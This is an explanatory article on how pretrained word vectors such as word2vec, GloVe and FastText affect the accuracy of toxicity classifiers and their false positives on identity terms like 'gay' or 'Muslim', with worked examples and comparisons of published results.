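# Pretrained Word Embeddings in Toxicity Classifiers: Effects on Accuracy and on the Treatment of Identity Terms

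## Word vectors, toxicity classifiers and identity terms

A word vector, or static word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word and stays the same in every sentence. A toxicity classifier is a model that scores text as abusive or not. Research on such models goes by several names, including toxicity, abusive language and hate speech detection. Many of these classifiers, especially those from before about 2020, represent words with pretrained vectors, which are learned beforehand from a large general corpus such as Wikipedia or a crawl of the web. These vectors give the classifier some information about hundreds of thousands of words before it trains on any labelled comments.

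Pretrained word vectors are attractive because they are learned from far more text than labelled collections of abuse contain. *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Park, Shin and Fung, 2018) uses about 18,000 sexist tweets for training, which average under 16 words each and total roughly 280,000 words. Google learned its best-known vectors from about 100 billion words. Vectors learned from general text also reflect how people tend to write about women, gay people or Muslims, which may be a drawback. Words that name a social group, such as "woman", "gay" or "Muslim", are called identity terms. Whether the associations around these terms affect what a classifier flags is an empirical question that is fairly hard to settle.

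### How a word becomes a vector

The underlying idea dates from the 1950s, when linguists such as Harris and Firth noticed that words with similar meanings tend to turn up in similar surroundings. Linguists call this the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with "ongchoi", a word that few English speakers know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious with garlic and goes well over rice, and who has read much the same about spinach and chard, will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green. (It is, more or less: another name for it is water spinach.)

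The crudest way to turn this into numbers is to count. Take every occurrence of a word, look at the few words on either side, and tally them. In counts that Jurafsky and Martin give from Wikipedia, "cherry" has "pie" nearby 442 times, "data" 8 times and "computer" twice, so on those three context words its vector is (442, 8, 2). "Digital" comes out as (5, 1683, 1670) and "information" as (5, 3982, 3325). The usual measure of how alike two such vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them:

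$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

The numerator, the dot product, is large when both vectors have large values in the same positions. The denominator divides out the vectors' lengths, so a common word does not score as similar to everything just because its counts are high. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The cosine is 0.018 for "cherry" and "information" and 0.996 for "digital" and "information".

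Count vectors have one number for each word in the vocabulary, and most of those numbers are zero. The pretrained vectors that developers download are much shorter, commonly 50 to 300 numbers, and no single number has a clear meaning. Cosine similarity measures how close two of these vectors are, just as it does for count vectors. In the example on Google's *word2vec* page, the words closest to "france" are "spain", with a similarity of 0.68, and "belgium", with 0.67.

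Which words count as similar depends on how many surrounding words the algorithm takes into account. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment with the word "Hogwarts". With two words of context on each side, its nearest neighbours were other fictional schools. With five, they were "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy", which belong to the same topic but are not schools. Similarity by topic is the concern with identity terms, since a group's name can end up near hostile words simply because people write the two together.

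### word2vec, GloVe and FastText

Word2vec learns vectors from a prediction task. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes one version, skip-gram with negative sampling. Every word starts with a random vector. The algorithm then moves through the corpus and pairs each word with its neighbours, so that "apricot jam" yields the real pair apricot–jam. It also draws words at random to make false pairs, such as apricot–Tolstoy. For each pair, it computes the dot product $x$ of the two vectors and converts it into a probability that the pair is real, using $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. It then moves the vectors of a real pair slightly closer together and those of a false pair slightly apart. On a large corpus, 2 to 5 false pairs for every real one are enough, but a small corpus needs 5 to 20. After training, the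 developer discards the prediction task and keeps the vectors. Word2vec also offers a reverse method, continuous bag of words (CBOW), which predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. Google's public set of vectors apparently comes from CBOW, according to a quotation from Mikolov on the documentation site Cultural Cartography, although readers of the 2013 paper might assume skip-gram.

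GloVe, short for Global Vectors, counts first and fits afterwards. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, go through the whole corpus once and record $X_{ij}$, the number of times word $j$ occurs near word $i$. They then search for the vectors that make this sum as small as possible:

$$J=\sum_{i,j=1}^{V} f(X_{ij})\left(w_i^{\top}\tilde w_j+b_i+\tilde b_j-\log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

Here $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, $w_i$ is the vector of word $i$, and $\tilde w_j$ is a separate vector for word $j$ as a neighbour. The terms $b_i$ and $\tilde b_j$ are single numbers, one per word, that account for how common each word is overall. (Statisticians call them biases, in a sense unrelated to prejudice.) The bracket is the difference between the predicted and actual logarithm of the count. The weight $f(x)$ equals $(x/100)^{3/4}$ for counts below 100 and 1 above that, which limits the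 influence of both rare, noisy pairs and very frequent ones. Pairs that never occur get a weight of zero, which greatly reduces the computation because they make up 75 to 95 per cent of the table.

The model uses logarithms because ratios of counts capture meaning better than raw counts do. In a corpus of 6 billion tokens, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely, while "water" (1.36) and "fashion" (0.96) had ratios close to 1. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so fitting log counts turns these ratios into differences between vectors.

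Facebook's FastText is based on *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016), which kept the skip-gram task and its false pairs but gave vectors to short character sequences as well as to whole words. "Where", for instance, contains "whe", "her" and "ere", along with longer sequences of up to six characters, and its vector is the sum of the vectors for these sequences and for the word itself. Vectors built this way are called subword vectors. They matter for abuse detection because word2vec and GloVe have no vector for an out-of-vocabulary word, one with no entry in the set, whereas FastText can build one from the word's character sequences.

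### The public vector sets

Most developers never run these algorithms themselves. The figures below come from the makers' own pages: Google's for word2vec, the Stanford NLP Group's for GloVe, and fastText's *English word vectors*, *Word vectors for 157 languages* and older *Wiki word vectors*. A token is a single occurrence of a word or punctuation mark.

| Set | Algorithm | Corpus | Tokens | Entries | Dimensions |
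|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | word2vec (CBOW) | Google News | about 100 billion words | 3 million words and phrases | 300 |
| GloVe 6B | GloVe | Wikipedia 2014, Gigaword 5 (newswire) | 6 billion | 400,000 | 50, 100, 200, 300 |
| GloVe 42B | GloVe | Common Crawl (web pages) | 42 billion | 1.9 million | 300 |
| GloVe 840B | GloVe | Common Crawl | 840 billion | 2.2 million | 300 |
| GloVe Twitter | GloVe | 2 billion tweets | 27 billion | 1.2 million | 25, 50, 100, 200 |
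| GloVe 2024 Wikipedia + Gigaword | GloVe | Wikipedia 2024, Gigaword 5 | 11.9 billion | 1.2 million | 50, 100, 200, 300 |
| GloVe 2024 Dolma | GloVe | part of Dolma (web pages, Reddit, books) | 220 billion | 1.2 million | 300 |
| fastText wiki-news, with or without subwords | FastText (CBOW) | Wikipedia 2017, UMBC web text, news | 16 billion | 1 million | 300 |
| fastText crawl, with or without subwords | FastText (CBOW) | Common Crawl | 600 billion | 2 million | 300 |
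| fastText, 157 languages | FastText (CBOW) | Common Crawl, Wikipedia | varies by language | varies | 300 |
| fastText, 294 languages | FastText (skip-gram) | Wikipedia | varies by language | varies | 300 |

Published descriptions of these sets are not always reliable. *SOS* (Elsafoury, Wilson and colleagues, 2022), a study of offensive stereotypes in 15 vector sets, lists the source of the two largest GloVe sets as Wikipedia and newswire text, but Stanford lists it as Common Crawl. The error matters to anyone tracing an association to its source, because the open web is a much rougher sample of English than an encyclopaedia. The study also covers sets built from even rougher text, including Urban Dictionary and the message boards 4chan and 8chan. There is a smaller disagreement about the word count for the FastText crawl set, which *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations*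 (Mikolov, Grave and colleagues, 2017) gives as 630 billion.

The plain text version of a FastText set contains one line per word and no word fragments, so developers need the binary version to build vectors for unseen words.

Stanford posted the 2024 GloVe vectors in July 2025. *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) reports that the new Wikipedia and newswire set contains more than 700,000 words that its 2014 counterpart lacked. These include "covid" and "tiktok", as well as the identity terms "nonbinary", "transwoman", "latinx", "bipoc" and "lgbtqia". A classifier that uses the older set therefore has no pretrained vectors for these identity terms, although the larger 2014 sets have wider vocabularies. Carlson and colleagues evaluated the new vectors on analogies, word similarity and the recognition of names in text. An evaluation on toxicity data would also be useful.

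### From a comment to a decision

A typical classifier splits a comment into tokens, looks up each token's vector and stacks the vectors in order. With most of the sets above, a ten-word comment becomes a grid of 10 rows and 300 columns. Words with no pretrained vector usually get a row of zeros or random numbers.

The next stage condenses the grid into one summary of the comment, and classifiers differ in how they do this. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small pattern detectors along the text. Park and colleagues used detectors that span three, four or five words and kept only each detector's strongest response, wherever in the tweet it occurred. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) works through the words in order and updates a running summary, which consisted of 512 numbers in their model. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) works similarly but has a separate memory cell that helps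 it retain information over longer stretches. Park and colleagues also tried a GRU with attention, which runs in both directions and learns to give some words more weight than others. In every design, a final layer converts the summary into a score between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which the comment counts as toxic.

During training, the developer can freeze the pretrained vectors, so that only the layers above them learn from the labelled comments, or fine-tune them, so that training adjusts the vectors along with those layers. Experiments often include a baseline that skips pretraining and starts from random vectors.

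Contextual models have largely replaced classifiers built on static word vectors at the top of accuracy rankings. A contextual model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, represents a word differently in each sentence, so "queer" in an insult and "queer" in the name of a film festival get different vectors. Carlson and colleagues still see a place for static vectors in low-resource settings, in models that must run on little computing power, and in work that prioritizes interpretability. Some moderation tools and filters for training data still use them.

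### Measuring errors

A false positive is a harmless comment that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a toxic comment that it misses. If 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic and a classifier flags 120 comments, of which 80 are toxic, it has made 40 false positives and 20 false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, here 80 out of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, and here equals 0.73. Accuracy is 94 per cent, which is less impressive than it sounds because a program that flagged nothing would reach 90 per cent.

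Unlike those figures, AUC does not change with the threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The overall AUC can be high even when harmless comments about one small group score just above the operator's threshold.

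### The identity-term problem

Park and colleagues open with the example of a classifier, trained on an existing dataset, that labelled "You are a good woman" as sexist. They say the word "woman" probably caused the mistake. The dataset of tweets they used to study sexism suggests how this can happen. Its makers searched for tweets containing terms common in sexist posts, such as "feminazi", and a third of the resulting tweets are labelled "sexist". Words for women appear often in the tweets with that label and so rarely in harmless ones that a classifier can learn to treat the words as signs of sexism.

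An ordinary test set would not reveal the problem, because its tweets come from the same skewed collection and the clue works there too. Park and colleagues therefore used templates such as "You are a (adjective) (identity term)" to generate 576 pairs of test sentences that differ only in gender. A fair classifier should give both sentences in a pair the same label. Their summary statistic, the equality difference, adds up how far each gender's error rate is from the overall rate.

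The labelled tweets could produce this error on their own, so none of this yet shows that the vectors contribute to it. The error is also only one of several ways a classifier can fail a group, and studies often mix them. Misclassifying "You are a good woman" is an error on text that mentions a group. A classifier can also make errors on abuse aimed at a group, such as missing a post that calls Muslims vermin but catching the same post about Christians. It can also make errors on text that members of a group write, such as harmless posts in African American English or a slur that gay friends use among themselves as a joke.

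A classifier can wrongly flag harmless mentions of a group, miss abuse aimed at it, or misjudge its members' own posts, and reducing one of these errors can increase another. Lowering the score of every comment that contains "Muslim" would reduce false positives on mentions but let through more abuse of Muslims, and it would do little for Muslim users whose posts never contain the word. Each error also requires different evidence. Templates are enough to study mentions, but studying abuse aimed at a group requires real examples with the target labelled, and studying errors on members' own writing requires some knowledge of who wrote each post, which datasets rarely include. Park and colleagues' templates include hostile patterns such as "I hate (identity term)", so they test for missed abuse in a narrow, formulaic way. Because a program generated the sentences, the results don't show how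 the classifier treats women's own posts.

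## How pretrained vectors shape what a classifier learns

A classifier can give a harmless comment about a gay man a high toxicity score for at least two reasons. One is that the pretrained vector for "gay" resembles the vectors of insults, so what the classifier learns about insults carries over to "gay" (the vector route). The other is that "gay" appears too often in the training comments that people labelled toxic (the label route), which can happen without pretrained vectors. The vector route is a side effect of what makes pretrained vectors useful.

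### How one insult carries over to others

Take a very simple classifier that scores one word at a time. It multiplies each number in the word's vector $x$ by a weight, adds the results to a constant $b$ (a bias, again in the statistical sense) and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, using the same function $\sigma$ as word2vec:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$$

Suppose the vectors are frozen. For a training example with label $y$, which is 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless, a standard training step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

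$$\Delta w=\eta\,(y-p)\,x$$

Because all words share these weights, the step changes the total for any other word $u$ by $\eta(y-p)(x\cdot u)$, plus a small shift in $b$ that is the same for every word. If $x$ is an insult with a toxic label, the score rises most for words whose vectors have a large dot product with $x$, whether or not those words occur in the training data. With random vectors, the classifier has to learn nearly every insult separately, because the cosine of two random 300-number vectors is usually within about 0.1 of zero.

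Andreas and Klein's *How much do word embeddings encode about syntax?* distinguishes two forms of this benefit in parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. A parser that has never seen "hey" can treat it like its neighbour "hello". It can also pool what it knows about words it has seen only a few times each, such as first names. Both should matter for abuse detection, since many insults are rare. *A Simple and Effective Approach for Fine Tuning Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019) applies the first idea to text classification. Words missing from a small training set still have vectors, so they still contribute to predictions.

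Pretrained vectors can help a lot when labels are few. In *Learning Emotion from 100 Observations*, Buechel, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) predicted how people had rated the emotion in short texts, using four datasets of between 192 and about 2,250 texts. Across five neural networks, the average correlation between predicted and human ratings was 0.63 with frozen pretrained vectors and 0.28 with randomly initialized vectors. On the smallest dataset, 192 Portuguese sentences, a linear model using word sequences as features reached a correlation of 0.16, while a similar model using averaged word vectors reached 0.62. The study measured emotion rather than toxicity, but both depend heavily on the tone of individual words.

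### The vector route

In an invented example with two numbers per word, "idiot" has the vector (0.9, 0.2), "gay" has (0.4, 0.7) and "tall" has (0.0, 0.6). In the training data, "idiot" appears in toxic comments, "tall" appears in harmless ones, and "gay" never appears. During training, "idiot" mainly pushes up the classifier's first weight, and "tall" pushes down the second. Suppose training ends with weights of 3 and 0 and a bias of −0.5.

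| Word | Vector | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | (0.9, 0.2) | 3 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 2.2 | 0.90 |
| gay | (0.4, 0.7) | 3 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.67 |
| tall | (0.0, 0.6) | 3 × 0.0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.38 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags "gay" although every label was correct and no labelled comment contained the word. The classifier has learned to associate a high first number in a vector with abuse, and the first number in the vector for "gay" is moderately high, perhaps because people on the web often wrote the word next to insults.

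ConceptNet's tutorial *How to make a racist AI without really trying* produces the same effect with real vectors. It trains a logistic regression, the type of classifier in the example, on frozen GloVe vectors to separate the positive and negative words in a standard sentiment list. The classifier labels 95 per cent of unseen list words correctly. A sentence's score is the average of its words' scores, and a higher score is more positive. "Let's go get Italian food" scores 2.04, while the same sentence with "Mexican" scores 0.39. "My name is Emily" scores 2.23 and "My name is Shaniqua" scores −0.47. Hostile training comments about particular groups can't explain these differences, because the classifier was trained only on a list of opinion words. Adding 800 neutral words to the training data barely changed the results.

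The tutorial then swaps in different vectors and measures bias with the F-value, which compares the variation in scores between four ethnic groups of names with the variation within them. The F-value was 13.0 for GloVe, 15.6 for Google's word2vec vectors and 3.8 for Numberbatch, ConceptNet's own set, which includes a debiasing step. Numberbatch also had the highest accuracy, at 97.5 per cent. The scores measure sentiment rather than toxicity, and the tutorial comes from the makers of Numberbatch. Numberbatch also draws on a database of general knowledge, so debiasing may not account for the whole drop. Still, the comparison shows fairly cleanly that a classifier can pick up bias from its pretrained vectors.

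### Why words of opposite tone can be neighbours

A word's vector reflects only the words that appear around it, so a neutral or even affectionate word can have a vector like that of an insult. "Good" and "bad", for example, both fit naturally into "the film was ...", and in Google's word2vec vectors the nearest neighbour of "bad" is "good". Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, suggests that this is because the two words play almost the same grammatical role. Similarly, a slur and the neutral name for a group could have similar vectors, since both refer to the same people and fit into many of the same sentences.

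The vectors still encode tone, or ConceptNet's classifier could not have reached 95 per cent on unseen words. Vectors that are close overall can still differ consistently in some direction, and a classifier with enough suitable examples can find that direction. With few examples, it may learn a cruder one that also picks out neighbouring words.

### The label route

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes how a classifier from Jigsaw, a Google unit, learned bias from its training labels. The researchers trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. "Gay" occurred in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of comments overall. In a test sample from the same collection, 9.6 per cent of comments were toxic. These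 figures imply that somewhat more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58), so a classifier with no other information would be right more often than not on this data if it labelled them all toxic. For "bisexual", which was rarer in toxic comments than overall, the same calculation gives about 3 per cent.

Dixon and colleagues used a convolutional network, which can in principle take account of the words around "gay". They argue that too few of the training comments required it to do so. If nearly all the comments containing the word are hostile, a classifier that ignores the context makes few mistakes on them, so training has little error to correct.

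A classifier with no word vectors can have the same problem. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, a student project by Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020), trained a logistic regression on word frequencies in comments from the Civil Comments platform. Among comments whose identity mentions had been checked, 14.9 per cent of those that mentioned an identity were toxic, against 6.8 per cent of the rest. The classifier's false positive rate was 3 per cent for comments that mentioned an identity and 1 per cent for those that didn't. This gap can't come from pretrained vectors, though the exact figures deserve little weight because the project used a single split of the data.

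### How the routes combine

With frozen vectors, bias from the training labels can spread beyond the words that cause it. Suppose that "gay" is common in toxic training comments and "bisexual" is not, as in the Wikipedia data. Training on "gay" raises the toxicity score of every word with a similar vector, probably including "bisexual". With random vectors, training on "gay" would have little effect on the score of "bisexual".

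The labels can also counteract the effect of the vectors. If the training data in the invented example also included many comments that contain "gay" and are labeled harmless, training could lower the second weight from 0 to −2. This would cut the score of "gay" from 0.67 to 0.33, but that of "idiot" only from 0.90 to 0.86. The classifier could have used these weights before, but the original data did little to push training toward them.

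Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, come closest to separating the effects of pretraining and training data in toxicity classification, though with the contextual model RoBERTa. They trained it on the Wikipedia comments after deleting those that mentioned any of 50 identity terms. A pretrained RoBERTa had almost the same pattern of false positives across the terms as before the deletion (a correlation of 0.93), and even flagged the single word "gay". A RoBERTa with no pretraining lost the pattern (a correlation of 0.09), but a small number of mentions in the training data brought it back. So either pretraining or the training data could produce the bias alone. However, the model without pretraining was much less accurate (67 per cent against 94 per cent in the main comparison), and some of its errors may be noise.

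Steed and colleagues also estimated how much the labels and the pretrained model each contributed when both could affect the classifier. A 10 per cent increase in the prevalence of toxic mentions of a term went with a 6.3 per cent higher false positive rate. An increase of one standard deviation in the pretrained model's negative associations with the term went with a 3.7 per cent higher rate. The labels seem to matter more, at least for this model and dataset.

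### Freezing and fine-tuning

Freezing the pretrained vectors leaves the vector for "gay" as it was learned from the general corpus, so associations from that corpus can still affect the word's score. Labels can change that score only through the weights that all words share, so they also affect the scores of words with similar vectors.

Fine-tuning also changes the vectors, but only those of words that occur in the labelled comments. In the invented example, each harmless comment containing "gay" would reduce the first number in the word's vector, and each toxic one would increase it. The word would drop below the threshold once that number fell under about 0.17. For common identity terms, fine-tuning should weaken the vector route and strengthen the label route. In Kim's experiments, after fine-tuning on film reviews, the nearest neighbours of "bad" were "terrible", "horrible", "lousy"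 and "stupid", and no longer included "good".

Fine-tuning doesn't move the vectors of terms that are missing from the labelled data. Madhyastha, Bansal and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping Unseen Words to Task-Trained Embedding Spaces*, point out that the system then uses a mixture of moved and unmoved vectors, which may not be comparable. They trained a small network to predict where fine-tuning would have moved the unseen words. On web text, this raised a parser's accuracy from 82.1 to 83.2 per cent in sentences with at least one such word, so the mismatch does reduce accuracy, though modestly. *NTUA-SLP at SemEval-2018 Task 1* (2018), which describes a system for detecting emotion in tweets, gives the same mismatch as its reason for freezing the vectors. An identity term that doesn't appear in the labelled comments is therefore still subject to the vector route after fine-tuning, and its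 score may be less predictable.

Rare terms have a different problem: Madhyastha and colleagues warn that the fine-tuned vectors of rare words tend to overfit, which means they fit the accidents of a few examples. "Transgender" appeared in 0.02 per cent of the Wikipedia comments, or roughly 25 of them, so a handful of insults among those could move its vector a long way.

Neither freezing nor fine-tuning pretrained vectors is more accurate in general. In Kim's tests on seven datasets of short texts, fine-tuned vectors were more accurate than frozen ones on five and slightly less accurate on two. *Word-Class Embeddings for Multiclass Text Classification* (2019) found a consistent advantage for fine-tuning in CNNs but not in LSTMs or attention models. On Buechel and colleagues' small emotion datasets, fine-tuning lowered the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.58, possibly because it gave the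 networks too many parameters to adjust.

### Pooling, attention and more data

Real classifiers score whole comments, and the way they combine words affects how much a single identity term can change the score. Suppose "gay" appears in a five-word comment and the other four words have vectors of (0, 0). If the invented classifier averages the five vectors, the comment scores 0.44 and is classified as harmless. If it instead uses max-pooling, the CNN step that keeps only the strongest responses, the comment scores 0.67, the same as "gay" alone. A real CNN is less extreme because its detectors cover several words at once, but max-pooling can still keep a strong response to an identity term, however much harmless text appears elsewhere in the comment.

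Attention can have a similar effect if training gives identity terms a large share of the weight. *SS-BERT* (2021) cites an investigation which found that a BERT toxicity classifier gave identity terms too much attention and neglected their context, which contributed to false positives. Park and colleagues suspected pooling and attention when their CNN and attention model showed larger gaps in false positives than their plain GRU. Both mechanisms should amplify a bad association whether it came from the vectors or the labels.

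More labelled data should weaken the vector route, because the classifier has to infer less about a word from its neighbours. In Andreas and Klein's parsing experiments, pretrained vectors improved the score from 72.0 to 72.4 with 300 training sentences and from 84.1 to 84.4 with 3,000. With the full set of almost 40,000, they lowered it slightly, from 90.7 to 90.1. Parsing depends more on grammar than on rare words, so the benefit may persist with larger training sets in abuse detection. More data does not weaken the label route if the comments are collected in the same skewed way, because they give the classifier more evidence for the same false rule. Adding harmless comments that contain the identity terms does help.

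### Predictions that separate the routes

Each route implies different results when an experimenter changes only one part of the system. The table gives the prediction for false positives on an identity term if each route operates alone.

| Change | Vector route only | Label route only |
|---|---|---|
| Swap one pretrained set for another | Errors change with the term's associations in each set | Errors stay roughly the same |
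| Debias the vectors | Errors fall | Errors stay roughly the same |
| Start from random vectors | Errors disappear | Errors remain |
| Delete the term from the labelled data | Errors remain | Errors disappear |
| Add harmless comments containing the term | Errors fall if training can offset the vector | Errors fall |

Rebalancing the labels is a good remedy, but it is a poor test of whether the problem comes from a skew in the labels or an association in the vectors, because both explanations predict an improvement. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance the identity terms, and the AUC on template sentences rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946, so the gain didn't come from the extra text alone. Deleting the identity term is more informative because the two explanations then predict opposite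 results.

Random vectors are also a flawed test because they usually make the whole classifier worse. A classifier that can barely tell abuse from praise may treat groups equally only because it scores every sentence about the same. This may partly explain why Park and colleagues found smaller gender gaps with random vectors than with pretrained ones.

Swapping one set of pretrained vectors for another and debiasing a set both leave the labels unchanged. But public vector sets differ in vocabulary and quality as well as in their associations, and debiasing can leave traces of an association that a classifier can pick up. A stricter test strengthens and weakens one association in the same vectors and checks whether the classifier's errors change with it. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) ran this test with frozen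 vectors and a hate speech CNN, and found no reliable correlation between the strength of the association and the classifier's errors.

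## Accuracy when only the word vectors are changed

In principle, it is easy to test how much the choice of vectors affects accuracy by retraining the same classifier on the same labelled comments with different vectors. The largest test of this kind in abuse detection is part of Elsafoury and colleagues' study of offensive stereotypes. They trained two classifiers on four collections of tweets, using each of 15 sets of frozen vectors.

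### Fifteen vector sets and two classifiers

The two classifiers are a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a plain network with two layers, and a BiLSTM, an LSTM that processes the tweet in both directions. HateEval contains 12,722 tweets (42 per cent hateful) and covers hate against immigrants and women. Twitter-Hate has 5,569 tweets (25 per cent hateful), Twitter-Racism 13,349 (15 per cent racist) and Twitter-Sexism 14,742 (23 per cent sexist). The researchers set aside 30 per cent of each dataset for testing, trained each classifier five times on different parts of the rest, and averaged the five F1 scores.

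The table gives F1 with the BiLSTM for ten of the sets. The last two columns are simple means over the four datasets.

| Vector set | HateEval | Twitter-Hate | Twitter-Racism | Twitter-Sexism | Mean, BiLSTM | Mean, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe 840B (Common Crawl) | 0.674 | 0.860 | 0.724 | 0.668 | 0.732 | 0.676 |
| FastText crawl | 0.675 | 0.843 | 0.741 | 0.654 | 0.728 | 0.682 |
| GloVe 42B (Common Crawl) | 0.675 | 0.839 | 0.740 | 0.648 | 0.726 | 0.669 |
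| GloVe Twitter | 0.671 | 0.851 | 0.699 | 0.668 | 0.722 | 0.667 |
| 4chan and 8chan | 0.661 | 0.840 | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.715 | 0.633 |
| GloVe 6B (Wikipedia, newswire) | 0.651 | 0.821 | 0.727 | 0.641 | 0.710 | 0.641 |
| FastText wiki-news | 0.650 | 0.827 | 0.706 | 0.653 | 0.709 | 0.673 |
| Urban Dictionary | 0.652 | 0.837 | 0.698 | 0.632 | 0.705 | 0.659 |
| word2vec (Google News) | 0.663 | 0.772 | 0.717 | 0.628 | 0.695 | 0.636 |
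| SSWE | 0.628 | 0.715 | 0.666 | 0.548 | 0.639 | 0.389 |

SSWE, a set designed for sentiment analysis, scores far below the rest. It has only 50 numbers per word and was trained on 10 million Twitter comments. With the MLP it scored 0.171 on Twitter-Sexism, which looks more like the result of a failed training run than a fair measure of the vectors.

Without SSWE, the choice of vectors matters much less. On Twitter-Hate, the remaining sets in the table score from 0.772 to 0.860, and leaving out word2vec would cut that range by more than half. On HateEval, scores range only from 0.628 to 0.675 even with SSWE included. Some of these gaps are probably noise. The Twitter-Hate test set has about 420 hateful tweets, so catching seven more of them would raise F1 by roughly 0.01, and the study doesn't report how much scores varied across the five runs.

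Changing the classifier had a more consistent effect. All 15 sets did better with the BiLSTM than with the MLP on every dataset. The next table leaves out SSWE and three debiased sets, whose BiLSTM scores were mostly close to those of the originals.

| Dataset | Average gain from MLP to BiLSTM | Gap between best and worst vectors, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| HateEval | 0.051 | 0.025 |
| Twitter-Hate | 0.082 | 0.088 |
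| Twitter-Racism | 0.034 | 0.048 |
| Twitter-Sexism | 0.063 | 0.040 |

This comparison overstates the relative effect of the vectors, because it uses the largest possible gain from changing them but an average gain from changing the classifier. A developer who switches between two reasonable sets of vectors would usually see a much smaller difference.

The study has no baseline with random vectors, so it doesn't measure how much pretraining adds to accuracy. But Park and colleagues got a higher AUC with pretrained vectors than with random ones on sexist tweets.

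### GloVe against FastText

With the BiLSTM, the choice between GloVe and FastText makes almost no difference once the corpora are similar. On Common Crawl, the two GloVe sets average 0.726 and 0.732 and FastText 0.728. On Wikipedia and news, GloVe averages 0.710 and FastText 0.709. The crawl sets are about 0.02 better under either algorithm, perhaps because the open web contains more of the language that people use in abusive tweets, or simply because the crawls are much larger. The MLP results are less tidy: FastText leads by 0.03 on Wikipedia and news and by about 0.01 on Common Crawl. (The FastText versions with subwords did no better overall than those without.)

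Even these pairs differ in more than the algorithm. FastText's Wikipedia and news set comes from more than twice as much text as its GloVe counterpart, which Elsafoury and colleagues used in the 200-number version. Other differences are harder to see:

- **Casing.** Stanford's 840B set distinguishes "Muslim" from "muslim", while its 42B and Twitter sets are all lower case. Elsafoury and colleagues put every tweet into lower case. With a cased set, the classifier therefore gets the vector for "muslim", which comes only from text whose writers didn't bother with the capital.
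- **Vocabulary.** In *Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019), a study of Wikipedia comments, Google's word2vec set had no entry for 2 to 2.4 per cent of word occurrences. The researchers gave all these words the same vector, the average of the whole vocabulary, so a misspelled insult looked identical to an unfamiliar surname. FastText's subword set covered every word. Two per cent is a small share, but the missing word may be the only insult in the comment.
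- **Tokenisation and cleaning.** Stanford's Twitter vectors include entries for placeholders that stand for links and user mentions. Elsafoury and colleagues deleted links and mentions, along with emoji and most stop words (very common words such as "the"), so the classifier could not use whatever the Twitter vectors encode about them.

The name "FastText" is also ambiguous. It can mean Facebook's pretrained vectors or vectors that researchers train themselves with the same software, as in *Is preprocessing of text really worth your time for online comment classification?* (2018). It can also mean a simple text classifier from Facebook that averages word vectors and can start from GloVe vectors.

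These differences make some results hard to interpret. For example, *A Survey of Toxic Comment Classification Methods* (2021) found that GloVe did better than FastText on online comments, the opposite of what was expected. The paper suggests that toxic words may not be rare enough to give FastText an advantage. That may be right, but a difference in the corpora or in the cleaning could produce the same result.

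### Do vectors from the same kind of text work better?

For classifying tweets, word vectors learned from tweets appear to work better than vectors learned from Wikipedia and newswire, but no better than vectors learned from a large sample of the web. The closest comparison in Elsafoury and colleagues' data is between the Twitter and Wikipedia–newswire GloVe sets, which use the same algorithm and the same 200 dimensions. With the BiLSTM, the Twitter set scored higher by 0.020 on HateEval, 0.030 on Twitter-Hate and 0.027 on Twitter-Sexism, but lower by 0.028 on Twitter-Racism. The Twitter set also comes from over four times as many tokens, so the source of the text may not explain the whole lead. Compared with the 42B crawl set, the Twitter vectors scored higher on two datasets and lower on two.

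Vectors trained on very rough text can match Google's word2vec set with far less training data. The Urban Dictionary vectors come from 200 million tokens, about one five-hundredth of the text used for word2vec, and have a slightly higher BiLSTM mean (0.705 against 0.695). The 4chan and 8chan vectors come from 30 million messages, have only 150 numbers per word, and average 0.715. Most of this advantage comes from word2vec's poor score on Twitter-Hate, and the sets are roughly level on the other three datasets. Still, the results suggest that using relevant text can make up for having much less of it.

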